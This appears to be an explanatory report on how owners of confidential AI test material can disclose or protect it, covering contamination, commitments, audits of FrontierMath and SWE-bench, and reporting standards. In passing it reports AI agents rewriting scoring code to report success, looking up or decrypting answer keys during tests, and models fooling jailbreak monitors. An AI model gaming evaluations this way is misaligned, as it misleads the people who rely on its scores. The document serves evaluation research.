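# Disclosure policies for confidential AI test material

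## What the test material is, and why its owner may keep it confidential

AI developers, government institutes and independent groups test AI models to learn what they can do and whether they are safe to release. The test material consists of questions or tasks, the correct answers, scoring rules, the software that puts the questions to the model, and a record of the replies. Much of it loses its value once outsiders have seen it, and some of it is dangerous to publish. In a disclosure policy, the holder of the material sets rules for who may use which parts of it, how and for what purpose, and what results they may take away.

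The policy matters because other people rely on the scores. A regulator who reads that a model passed a safety test may want to check the claim, but this often requires the material that the holder withholds. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. One of its examples is a company's claim that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. The company typically withholds the prompts and the instructions given to the people who rated the replies, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

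### The kinds of test material

The parts of a test give away different things.

- Prompts are the questions or tasks themselves. Anyone who has them can train a model on them, and a list of questions about weapons also points a reader towards the problems that experts think matter.
- Answer keys hold the correct replies. A developer that trains on the key can change a score without changing the model's general ability. Where the subject is weapons, the key contains the dangerous knowledge.
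- Scoring rules include the chosen metric and any rubric, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a grading framework with explicit criteria for each scoring level. A reader of a detailed rubric learns most of what a good answer contains, even without the key.
- Test software runs the model and grades it. Its flaws are worth knowing to anyone who wants a high score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list cases in which agents (models that use tools and act in many steps) exploited bugs in scoring code or rewrote the code to report success.
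- Transcripts record what happened in a test. Kirgis and colleagues want them to include the grader's input, rubric and decision beside the agent's actions. A transcript that complete exposes the prompt and the scoring rule at once, along with anything dangerous the model wrote. It may also expose secrets of the company that made the model, such as its standing instructions and its chain of reasoning.

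Metadata are facts about the material, such as its size, subject, origin and scoring method. They usually reveal much less than the material itself, though a precise enough description can let a reader guess at the contents.

### The parties, and an example

The owner holds the test material and decides who may use it and how. The developer made the model under test and holds its weights, the learned numbers that define the model. The verifier is anyone who must decide whether to believe a reported result: a regulator, an auditor, a reviewer or the public. One body can fill two of these roles, as when a developer writes its own tests.

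Sometimes a third party holds the owner's test material and runs the tests on developers' models. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which NIST, the US standards institute, takes unpublished datasets from their owners and models from developers, runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model.

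Suppose an owner holds 1,000 secret four-option questions on hazardous chemistry. A developer's model answers 870 correctly, and a regulator must decide whether to believe the result. Blind guessing would give about 250 correct answers, so luck does not explain the score. If the questions are a fair sample of their subject, a 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 85% to 89%. The regulator has other reasons for doubt. The answer key might be wrong, or somebody might have miscounted. The owner might have changed the questions after seeing the model's answers. The developer might have supplied a different model from the one it sells, or the model might have seen the questions before.

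One real test of this form is *The WMDP Benchmark*, in which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge useful to attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the 408 chemistry questions in that set, and states that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. Li and colleagues likewise argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires. So even a regulator who accepts the figure of 870 learns only that the model knows a good deal of hazardous chemistry, not how far that would help somebody use it.

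### Contamination and misuse

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Developers train language models on large parts of the internet, so published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. Some owners add a "canary string", a distinctive marker that helps detect the text in a training set. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), mentions canary strings but warns that keeping public information out of training data remains difficult. It advises holding back part of each dataset, probably a large part, because a developer can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) withholds the full dataset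 of VirBench, a test for agents that retrieve data on viruses, for this reason and invites researchers to ask for access.

Test material can leak without being published. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) takes the strict view that a test has leaked as soon as its data goes online or is sent to a model on somebody else's computer. Contamination can also happen without training. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes contamination before a test from contamination during it, when an agent with web access looks up the published questions and answers. Kirgis and colleagues report that web-browsing agents did this by opening the test's dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The case for releasing test material depends partly on how much contamination distorts scores, which is an empirical question.

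On a test of dangerous knowledge, a score can be too high or too low. A model that has memorised the answer key scores too high. But the developer in the example would not want a score of 870, and if it had seen the 1,000 questions, it could train the model to fail or refuse those in particular. The score would fall, but the rest of the model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry would not change.

The other harm is misuse. Li and colleagues judged that a dataset of sensitive facts would make attackers more capable, so they wrote questions about precursors to those facts, close relatives of them, or single components. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled information, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The work cost more than $200,000. Anyone may use the resulting test, but it measures only a proxy for the sensitive knowledge. An owner that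 wants to ask about the sensitive facts directly cannot publish its test on these terms. ISED would restrict such datasets to vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose. It is just as wary of publishing tests of jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, because the test material would show people how to attack the model.

Contamination is chiefly a reason to keep questions from developers. Misuse is a reason to keep them from the public, but a developer may need the dangerous findings in detail to repair its model. Contamination is also easier to undo. An owner can replace contaminated questions with some work, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once they are public.

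### What each side hides and what it needs

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict between a developer and an outside evaluator, who usually owns the test material. A privacy problem arises when the evaluator requires information that the developer wants to keep private. Another arises when the developer requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private. If both problems exist, the two have a mutual privacy problem.

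The developer's confidential material includes the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, its architecture, the training methods and the training data, which may hold personal or copyrighted text. It also includes details of the safeguards, which an attacker could use. The evaluator wants much of this. It needs to know which version of the model it is testing, because a company could submit one version and sell another. It also needs a version without safeguards to measure the most the model can do, and some way to compare the training data with the test to rule out contamination.

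The evaluator's private set contains the questions, methods and metrics. Bucknall and colleagues use Volkswagen to illustrate the danger of test methods being known. Its cars contained software that detected the US emissions test from inputs such as steering position and speed, and changed the engine's behaviour during the test. An AI developer would have little need for such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

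The developer wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects whatever it learns. The obvious way to get this is to watch the evaluator at work, but that reveals the questions, which the developer has no direct need to read.

Today the evaluator usually bears the risk. It sends its prompts through an application programming interface (API), a connection to a model running on the developer's servers, and must trust the developer's word that nobody keeps a copy. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, describes a choice between the company handing over its model and the evaluator handing over its test. As a compromise, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept a fully private set away from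 companies' APIs.

Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secrecy for evaluators. The first is that hidden tests may be bad, so the public should be able to inspect them. They find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators and that tests on more sensitive subjects should be kept more secret. Much of this objection still stands, because the verifier would have to trust an accreditor when it had hoped to check the test itself. The second is that developers could help if they knew more about the tests. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic remarked that it could have made the audit more successful had it known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an evaluator with deeper access to the model could gain much of the same benefit, and that independence may justify some repeated effort.

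### The five properties of structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a vocabulary for these demands. An arrangement has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. The paper divides this aim into five properties and illustrates each with a posted letter.

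- Input privacy lets somebody process information without reading it, as an envelope lets the post office carry a letter. In the example, a computer would put the 1,000 questions to the model while the developer read none of them.
- Output privacy prevents a recipient from working back from the result to the inputs. The letter-writer achieves it by leaving sensitive matters out of the letter. A total of 870 reveals very little about any one question; a list of right and wrong answers reveals more.
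- Input verification lets a recipient check where the inputs came from or whether they have some stated property, as a signature does. The regulator would use it to confirm that the questions are the ones the owner fixed beforehand and that the model is the one on sale.
- Output verification lets a recipient check the processing, as an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter on its way. Here it would establish that this model, these questions and this key do give 870.
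- Flow governance guarantees to everyone with a stake that the agreed use will remain the agreed use. Their image is a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. For the owner it would mean that the developer cannot later reuse the questions or extract extra results.

In these terms, verifiability is how much a verifier can check without taking someone's word, and it depends on input and output verification. Leakage is whatever a recipient learns about the test material, intended or not. It can happen during processing if input privacy is weak, or through the result if output privacy is weak. The disclosure policy covers flow governance.

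Trask and colleagues name three reasons why verifiability and low leakage are hard to achieve together. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can use it as they like, constrained only by legal or social penalties. The bundling problem is that one fact often cannot be believed without seeing others. For example, a driver's licence proves a person's age only if the whole card is visible, and a regulator can judge an answer key only by reading the questions. Appointing a trusted overseer eases both problems but creates a third, the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows everything and somebody must watch them. They argue that cryptography and special hardware can ease the bundling and oversight problems, but that the copy problem will never go away entirely.

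### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. If the owner publishes the hash of its question file before the test and shows the file to the regulator a year later, the regulator can recompute the hash and detect any change. A bare hash does not protect contents that are easy to guess. Given the hash of a single multiple-choice answer, anyone could hash the letters A, B, C and D and see which one matches. The owner therefore mixes a long random string into the file before hashing it. The published hash is then called a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that a commitment must be hiding, meaning that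 it leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that its maker cannot feasibly reveal two different contents that match it.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the file. If the owner signs the statement "870 of 1,000", the regulator can tell that it came from the owner and that nobody has altered it since, though the statement may still be false. The regulator also needs to know whose public key it is, so a trusted body usually issues a certificate identifying the key's holder. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain in hardware, where chip makers certify a key inside each chip and the chip signs a hash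 of the software running in its enclave. An enclave is an isolated part of the computer whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The assurance fails if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

### The disclosure modes

A disclosure mode is a way of giving access to test material, and an owner can combine several. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy protection for agents that operate computer screens, has a public part and a private part, and reports only aggregate scores for the private one. Its makers run the private part through the model supplier's API, so the questions still reach a computer they don't control. The first three rows of the table describe what the owner chooses to show, but running a test through the developer's API also exposes the prompts to the developer.

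| Disclosure mode | What the developer sees | What the verifier sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | All the material | All the material | All the material |
| Description and commitment | Metadata, the commitment and the score | Metadata, the commitment and the score | Metadata, the commitment and the score |
| Selective evidence under contract | The parts its contract allows | The parts its contract allows, up to the whole | A summary and the score |
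| Test by a custodian, who can read the material and holds the model | The score | The score and the custodian's account of the test | The published score |
| Confidential computation | The agreed outputs, without the owner's prompts | The agreed outputs and a signed record of the software used | Whatever the parties agree to publish |
| Zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else | The statement and the proof; also the material, if the developer computes the proof | The statement and the proof | The statement and the proof, if published |

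## The case for releasing the material

The main argument for full release is that anyone can then check the result, including people the owner would never have thought to ask. If the owner of the hazardous chemistry test published everything, the regulator, a rival company, a chemist or a curious student could put the 1,000 questions to the model and see whether the result was again 870. An owner that keeps its material private can still hire reviewers, but it chooses them and decides how long they look and who hears what they found.

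Rerunning a test would expose a miscounted score, but someone has to read the questions to find errors in the answer key, because a wrong key gives the same score every time. Suppose a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge has 1,000 questions and 50 of the keyed answers are wrong. A model that knew all the chemistry would score 950, and a regulator who saw only the total would think the model had gaps in its knowledge, so the errors would make it look safer than it is.

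### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an evidential inversion, in which more consequential claims about AI come with less public evidence. For the least consequential claims, ordinary machine learning results such as accuracy at recognising images, researchers usually publish the code, the model and a fixed test set. Next come general knowledge tests, whose questions are often public. For safety tests, companies tend to give only a summary figure. Reports of red-teaming, in which hired experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model, usually describe the exercise in prose but omit the protocol. For the overall conclusion that a model poses little risk to society, they find almost no method that a reader could trace.

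The ranking is their own judgement, though they draw on two surveys of company transparency. They also point out that the claims change in kind, from results such as "The model scored 87%" to verdicts such as "The model is safe enough to release". To assess a verdict, a reader needs the threshold and the reasons for it as well as the score.

Advocates of release base their case partly on how little companies publish. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford survey, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on information about the model itself, and no developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests. Yet twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year and used safety claims to justify model releases.

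Other evidence suggests that the missing details affect the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Chouldechova and colleagues (2025), who found that comparisons of attack success rates across models often compare unlike things, so much of the difference comes from measurement choices. They also cite Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who showed that leading models can write replies that fool every automatic monitor they tested for judging whether a jailbreak worked. Readers could notice either problem if they had the prompts, replies and grading instructions, but not from a percentage alone.

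Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as their main case because they know of no release that was more cooperative. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, published their own evaluations. Even so, important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, the capability tests relied largely on internal methods, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

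This evidence shows that outsiders cannot check the most important claims, but not that those claims are wrong more often than others. The transparency index also covers many matters besides test material. Re-examinations of well-known tests give a better idea of how much error a check might find.

### What the audits found, and who could have found it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it keeps mostly private. When the set launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch also ran a bounty programme for errors.

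The true share of faulty problems was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and a month later Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of what must have been 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model scored higher on the corrected set, while the rankings stayed similar. The faulty problems had therefore made all the models look worse at mathematics than they were.

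Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems that remain. Outsiders therefore cannot read at least 123 of the 135 corrected problems, and could not have found the errors in them. For a year and a half, outsiders who doubted the figure of 1 in 20 had no way to contest it, and they now have to take the corrections on trust. However, the private test's owner did find its own errors, and published the count even though it was embarrassing.

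The public tests had no better record. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept the sound ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this way, so the true share could be higher.

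The most common fault was a test that required something that was not in the task description. In one task, from the code checker pylint, the hidden test imports a function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail. Anyone can confirm this in the public files, but only people given access by Epoch can check a corrected FrontierMath problem.

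OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test set by another company, and later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on the set's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter compared each task's instructions, tests and failed attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the code and inspected the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers, working separately with five assigned to each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Some of these faults raise scores, because a test that checks too little lets an incomplete repair pass.

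This second audit is good evidence for release, since OpenAI didn't make SWE-Bench Pro and could examine it in such depth because the tasks were public. A smaller but clearer example comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), who found a fault in a free grading program from the research group EleutherAI while using it to mark mathematics answers for *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. When they gave the program the test's own reference solutions, which should have earned full marks, it scored them at about 70%. They worked with the program's developers to correct the fault, and warn that scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. Two of the paper's twelve authors belong to EleutherAI, but anyone with the program and the answers could have found the fault.

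Publishing test material lets outsiders look for faults but doesn't ensure that anyone will. SWE-bench Verified was widely used and had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its count of faults. The FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro audits both used AI for the first pass and experts for the rest, and the owner of a private test can do the same. Release matters more after an audit, because it lets other people check the auditor's work.

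### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI was the only company outside Epoch AI that could have looked for the faults in FrontierMath. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions of all but 50. For those 50, OpenAI was to receive only the statements, so that Epoch could test models against answers that no developer held. Epoch was still finalising this holdout set when it wrote the explanation, after OpenAI had announced o3's record score on FrontierMath. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An outside auditor would therefore need permission from a company whose own models are ranked on the benchmark.

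The public learned of this late because Epoch's contract required OpenAI's consent before Epoch could name it as the funder. Epoch asked for consent before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with them. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

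This is a conflict of interest for both parties. OpenAI could read the answers to a test on which it advertised its results, and Epoch depended on OpenAI's money to build the test. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, made the same point. One of them wanted a written, legally binding commitment about the data, arguing that breaking it would carry more legal risk than breaking a vague verbal one. The complaint is that outsiders had to rely on a promise they could not read, even though OpenAI, which made it, had the most to gain from breaking it. OpenAI's possession of the solutions is not evidence that it trained on them.

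Private curators can also favour a developer in how they run a test. Trask and colleagues cite the case of a company that tried 27 versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the best. But full release would have been an odd remedy for FrontierMath, because it would have ended OpenAI's advantage by giving every developer the answers. Epoch could have met most of the criticism by publishing the contract terms at the launch, without releasing any problems. It has since promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the outset.

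### How much contamination distorts a score

The usual objection to release is contamination. An early attempt to measure it, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), examined 31 models on two public sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Developers may train models on each set's training section, but not on its test section.

The method rests on the fact that a model predicts familiar text better than new text. Xu and colleagues picked five points in each problem and asked the model to continue with the next five tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems and repeated the exercise. A model that understands the mathematics should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the wording should do worse on the paraphrase. They express the drop as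 a share of the original accuracy:

δ = (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the paraphrase) / accuracy on the original

In the worked example, a model's score falls from 38.47% to 21.52%, a relative drop (δ) of about 44%. A much larger δ on the training section than on the test section suggests that the developer trained the model on the training section.

By this measure, about half of the models may have used the training sections. There is less evidence that they used the test sections. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at all five points in 223 problems from the GSM8K training section, but in only 25 from the MATH test section. The method also misses some contamination. If a model has seen both sections, the two values of δ may be similar. If its developer reworded the problems before training, the exact continuations will not match. Aquila2, a model whose developer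 had accidentally exposed it to the whole GSM8K test section, did poorly at exact continuation because it had learned a different answer format.

Xu and colleagues had to guess what data finished models had been trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this by training dozens of small models from scratch and contaminating them on purpose. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test section into ordinary web text and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. The largest model had 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

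With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, but at around 100 their scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

A single copy did leave a trace. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the models' loss on the correct solutions, meaning how badly they predicted the text, and fitted it to a standard formula:

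L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies, and E is a floor that the loss would not get below with any amount of extra computing power. C₀ and α set how quickly the loss approaches the floor. The floor was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Nearly all the models trained on even one copy got below the uncontaminated floor. If the formula holds at every scale, one copy improved prediction of the answers' text more than unlimited computing power would have, but it did little to raise the score.

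The implications for a frontier model are unclear. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test section come to about 140 million, or 2% of the total. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need more than 140,000 copies to reach that share. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more fresh text diluted the effect of contamination. But larger models gained more from a given number of copies, and all the models tested were far below the size at which a model can both reason and remember.

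Much larger models do memorize published tests. For its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their reference solutions and had it prompt three other models, each from a different company, for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the answers. The audit doesn't estimate how many points the models gained from memorization.

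In SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests and contamination made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one of them, the hidden test required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not mention, yet GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. Only a model that has seen the answer passes such a task, so faulty tests favor contaminated models.

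Publishing test material is somewhat less risky because memorised answers break down under certain changes. Changing the numbers in a problem completely exposed memorisation in the small models. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also exposed it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The effect was larger for long solutions, because one error takes the model off the text it has memorised. These checks would work less well on the hazardous chemistry test, where a model has to remember only one letter per question. Its owner could still publish the questions and keep a reworded set private. A much higher score on the published set would then be a warning sign of memorisation.

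### Protections on released files

An owner can also try to keep published files out of training data. The four common methods are canary strings, encrypted archives, gated downloads and licence terms, and each relies on somebody's cooperation.

A canary string is a long random marker that the owner puts in every file. A developer can then search its training data for the marker and delete whatever contains it. Anyone can later check whether the finished model can complete the marker, which would suggest that it was trained on the files. The method fails if the developer does not search, or if people copy the questions without the marker. A marker in the test files of SWE-bench Verified would have missed the main source of contamination, because the tasks and their solutions come from public software projects that many developers use for training. OpenAI still recommends that developers filter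 strictly for canary strings.

Xu and colleagues advise owners to encrypt a test set before uploading it, and OpenAI suggests password protection. A program that collects web pages for training then picks up only a scrambled file. But strangers need the password to rerun the test, so the owner has to make it easy to get, and encryption then prevents little beyond accidental collection. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model identified the BrowseComp test while taking it and decrypted the answers.

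A gated download requires each person to log in, and often to give a name and accept conditions, before receiving the file. Web crawlers cannot get past the form, and the owner has a list of everyone who was given access. Once somebody has the file, though, one careless upload puts the questions on the open web.

Licence terms can forbid training on the material or make it legally awkward. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), a brief news summary, mentions that SWE-Bench Pro draws on code with restrictive licences, which a cautious company might leave out of its training data. It also reports that models scoring about 70% on SWE-bench Verified dropped to about 23% on the newer set. The drop is weak evidence that the licences work, because the newer tasks are also longer and harder. OpenAI's own probing, which is more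 relevant, found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution. The set's more recent date could also explain this result, and neither comparison tests canary strings, encryption or gates.

OpenAI, which had the most success in auditing public tests, concluded from its first audit that the field needs more tests whose tasks experts write privately. It cited its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the answers, as an example.

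### Misuse

None of these protections helps much when the material is dangerous. Encrypting hazardous chemistry questions with an easily available password keeps them out of training sets, but someone who wants to make a weapon can still decrypt them, and a licence would deter that person even less.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and do not ask anyone to publish dangerous material. Their proposal for the NeurIPS conference has three tiers, only one of which is full public release. They answer the objection that the most important safety tests are too sensitive to share by saying that there are options besides publishing and withholding. Ethics boards read confidential patient records, cleared scientists review classified work, and security teams examine the details of a software flaw before the public learns of it. If even a confidential reviewer cannot see the evidence, Vishwarupe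 and colleagues think the researchers should make a weaker claim.

That answer gives up the benefit of letting strangers check the material. A panel of reviewers can find errors in an answer key, but somebody has to choose the panel, and the public has to trust it. Full release remains the best choice for material that is neither dangerous nor easy to memorize, which often includes grading software. The owner of the chemistry test could publish its grading program with a few harmless sample questions and answers, and anyone could then repeat the check that exposed the EleutherAI fault. The 1,000 real questions and their key would stay private, so any errors in them would be as hard for outsiders to find as those in FrontierMath.

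## Publishing a description and a commitment instead of the material

Few people who read a test result want to rerun the test. A regulator reading a safety report mainly needs to know what the questions covered, how the grading worked, which version of the model took the test and how uncertain the score is. The test's owner can publish all of this while keeping every question private. ISED recommends this approach for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. It says evaluators should explain how they created and validated the dataset, and add enough metadata, possibly with some invented examples, for readers to assess the result.

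A description also supplies facts that the questions alone would not. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a published biology test. OpenAI had made the multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. Anyone who downloaded the original test could learn of the change only from OpenAI's description.

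The weakness of this approach is that readers have to trust the owner's description. A commitment, a short published value that fixes a file's contents, slightly reduces that dependence.

### What the reporting schemes require

ISED says an evaluator should state what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings it used, what the limits of the results are, and whether anyone involved has a conflict of interest. In one of ISED's examples of a limit, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. How much detail to give depends on whether the audience is the public, a trusted body such as a government, or the developer.

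STREAM is a detailed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a report on the 1,000 hazardous chemistry questions would explain which threat the test is relevant to and what score would rule the dangerous capability in or out. It would give the number and format of the questions, how the owner wrote and checked the answer key, the score with its uncertainty, and the results of human experts on the same questions. It would identify the exact model version and any active safeguards, which can lower the score. It would also cover how long the developer had to study the results before release, what evidence would overturn its conclusion, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

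One item on the checklist is a sample question with the model's response, which could be dangerous to publish for a test of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave out such details, give them to an independent third party such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The reader then relies on the third party's word instead of the developer's. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can do well on it if the report describes the test well.

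*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. According to the paper, several developers already share many details with national AI safety institutes. It argues for fuller public reports because a wider range of experts could then suggest improvements to the methods.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present the scheme with the widest scope in *Evaluation Cards*. They screened 748 papers on AI evaluation, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations, which they sorted into five stages: design, preparation, execution, upkeep and publication. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 people according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). Software fills in most of an Evaluation Card by collecting what others have already published about a model and a test, whereas earlier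 schemes relied on people to fill in forms, and few did.

Each score on a card has a path that shows exactly what it measures. For example, the path for the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that the figure is accuracy on the advanced section of a test called MATH-500, taken from a collection of results published by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who read only the claim might compare it with a score on different questions.

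Reuel and colleagues applied the scheme to 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing. The median test had documentation for 10.7% of the fields. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party reported a result. When a developer and a third party both reported one, the third party supplied the basic settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. When several organisations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

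Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the software failed to read correctly. Even so, many of these tests, including MATH and SWE-bench, are public, so confidentiality cannot explain their thin descriptions. Owners of private tests could publish far more than is now usual without coming close to revealing the questions.

### What metadata can give away

A fuller description is riskier, because facts that help a regulator can also help someone cheat or do harm. The table applies this to the hazardous chemistry test.

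| Published fact | Value to a regulator | Value to a cheat or an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with four options each | Gives the chance score of 250 and the margin of error | Very little |
| Number of questions on each topic | Shows whether the test covers the main threats | Lists the topics that experts consider dangerous, and the ones they left out |
| Books and databases behind the questions | Helps in judging the answer key | Narrows the search for the answers |
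| One sample question | Shows the difficulty | Serves as a pattern for practice questions |

The list of topics is the hardest part to decide on. Suppose it shows 400 questions on making toxic substances, 600 on handling them and none on obtaining the ingredients. The regulator should know about that gap, since it is a flaw in the test. But a developer that wanted a low score could train its model to refuse questions about making and handling, and leave it as helpful as before about obtaining ingredients. An attacker could infer from the same list that nobody had measured what the model knows about obtaining them. The owner can reduce the risk by publishing broad headings and giving the full breakdown only to the regulator.

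A topic alone can also be hazardous if it draws attention to a weapon that nobody had been considering. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) cites a magazine article on al-Qaeda's computer files, which reported that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how simple they were to produce. That is a single case, and an attacker would learn nothing new from a heading as broad as "toxic chemistry", but might from one that named a particular substance. Before evaluators publish anything about jailbreak tests, ISED wants them to work out what readers could infer, because a close enough description of a prompt may let somebody reconstruct it.

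### How a commitment works, step by step

A properly made commitment reveals nothing about the topics or the questions. For the chemistry test, the procedure has four steps.

1. The owner puts the questions, answer key and scoring rules into one file, m, and generates a random value, r, of 256 bits.
2. Software computes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other.
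3. Before the test, the owner publishes c in a place that records the date and that the owner cannot edit later. It keeps r and m secret.
4. After the test, the owner gives r and m to the regulator, who computes the hash again and compares it with c.

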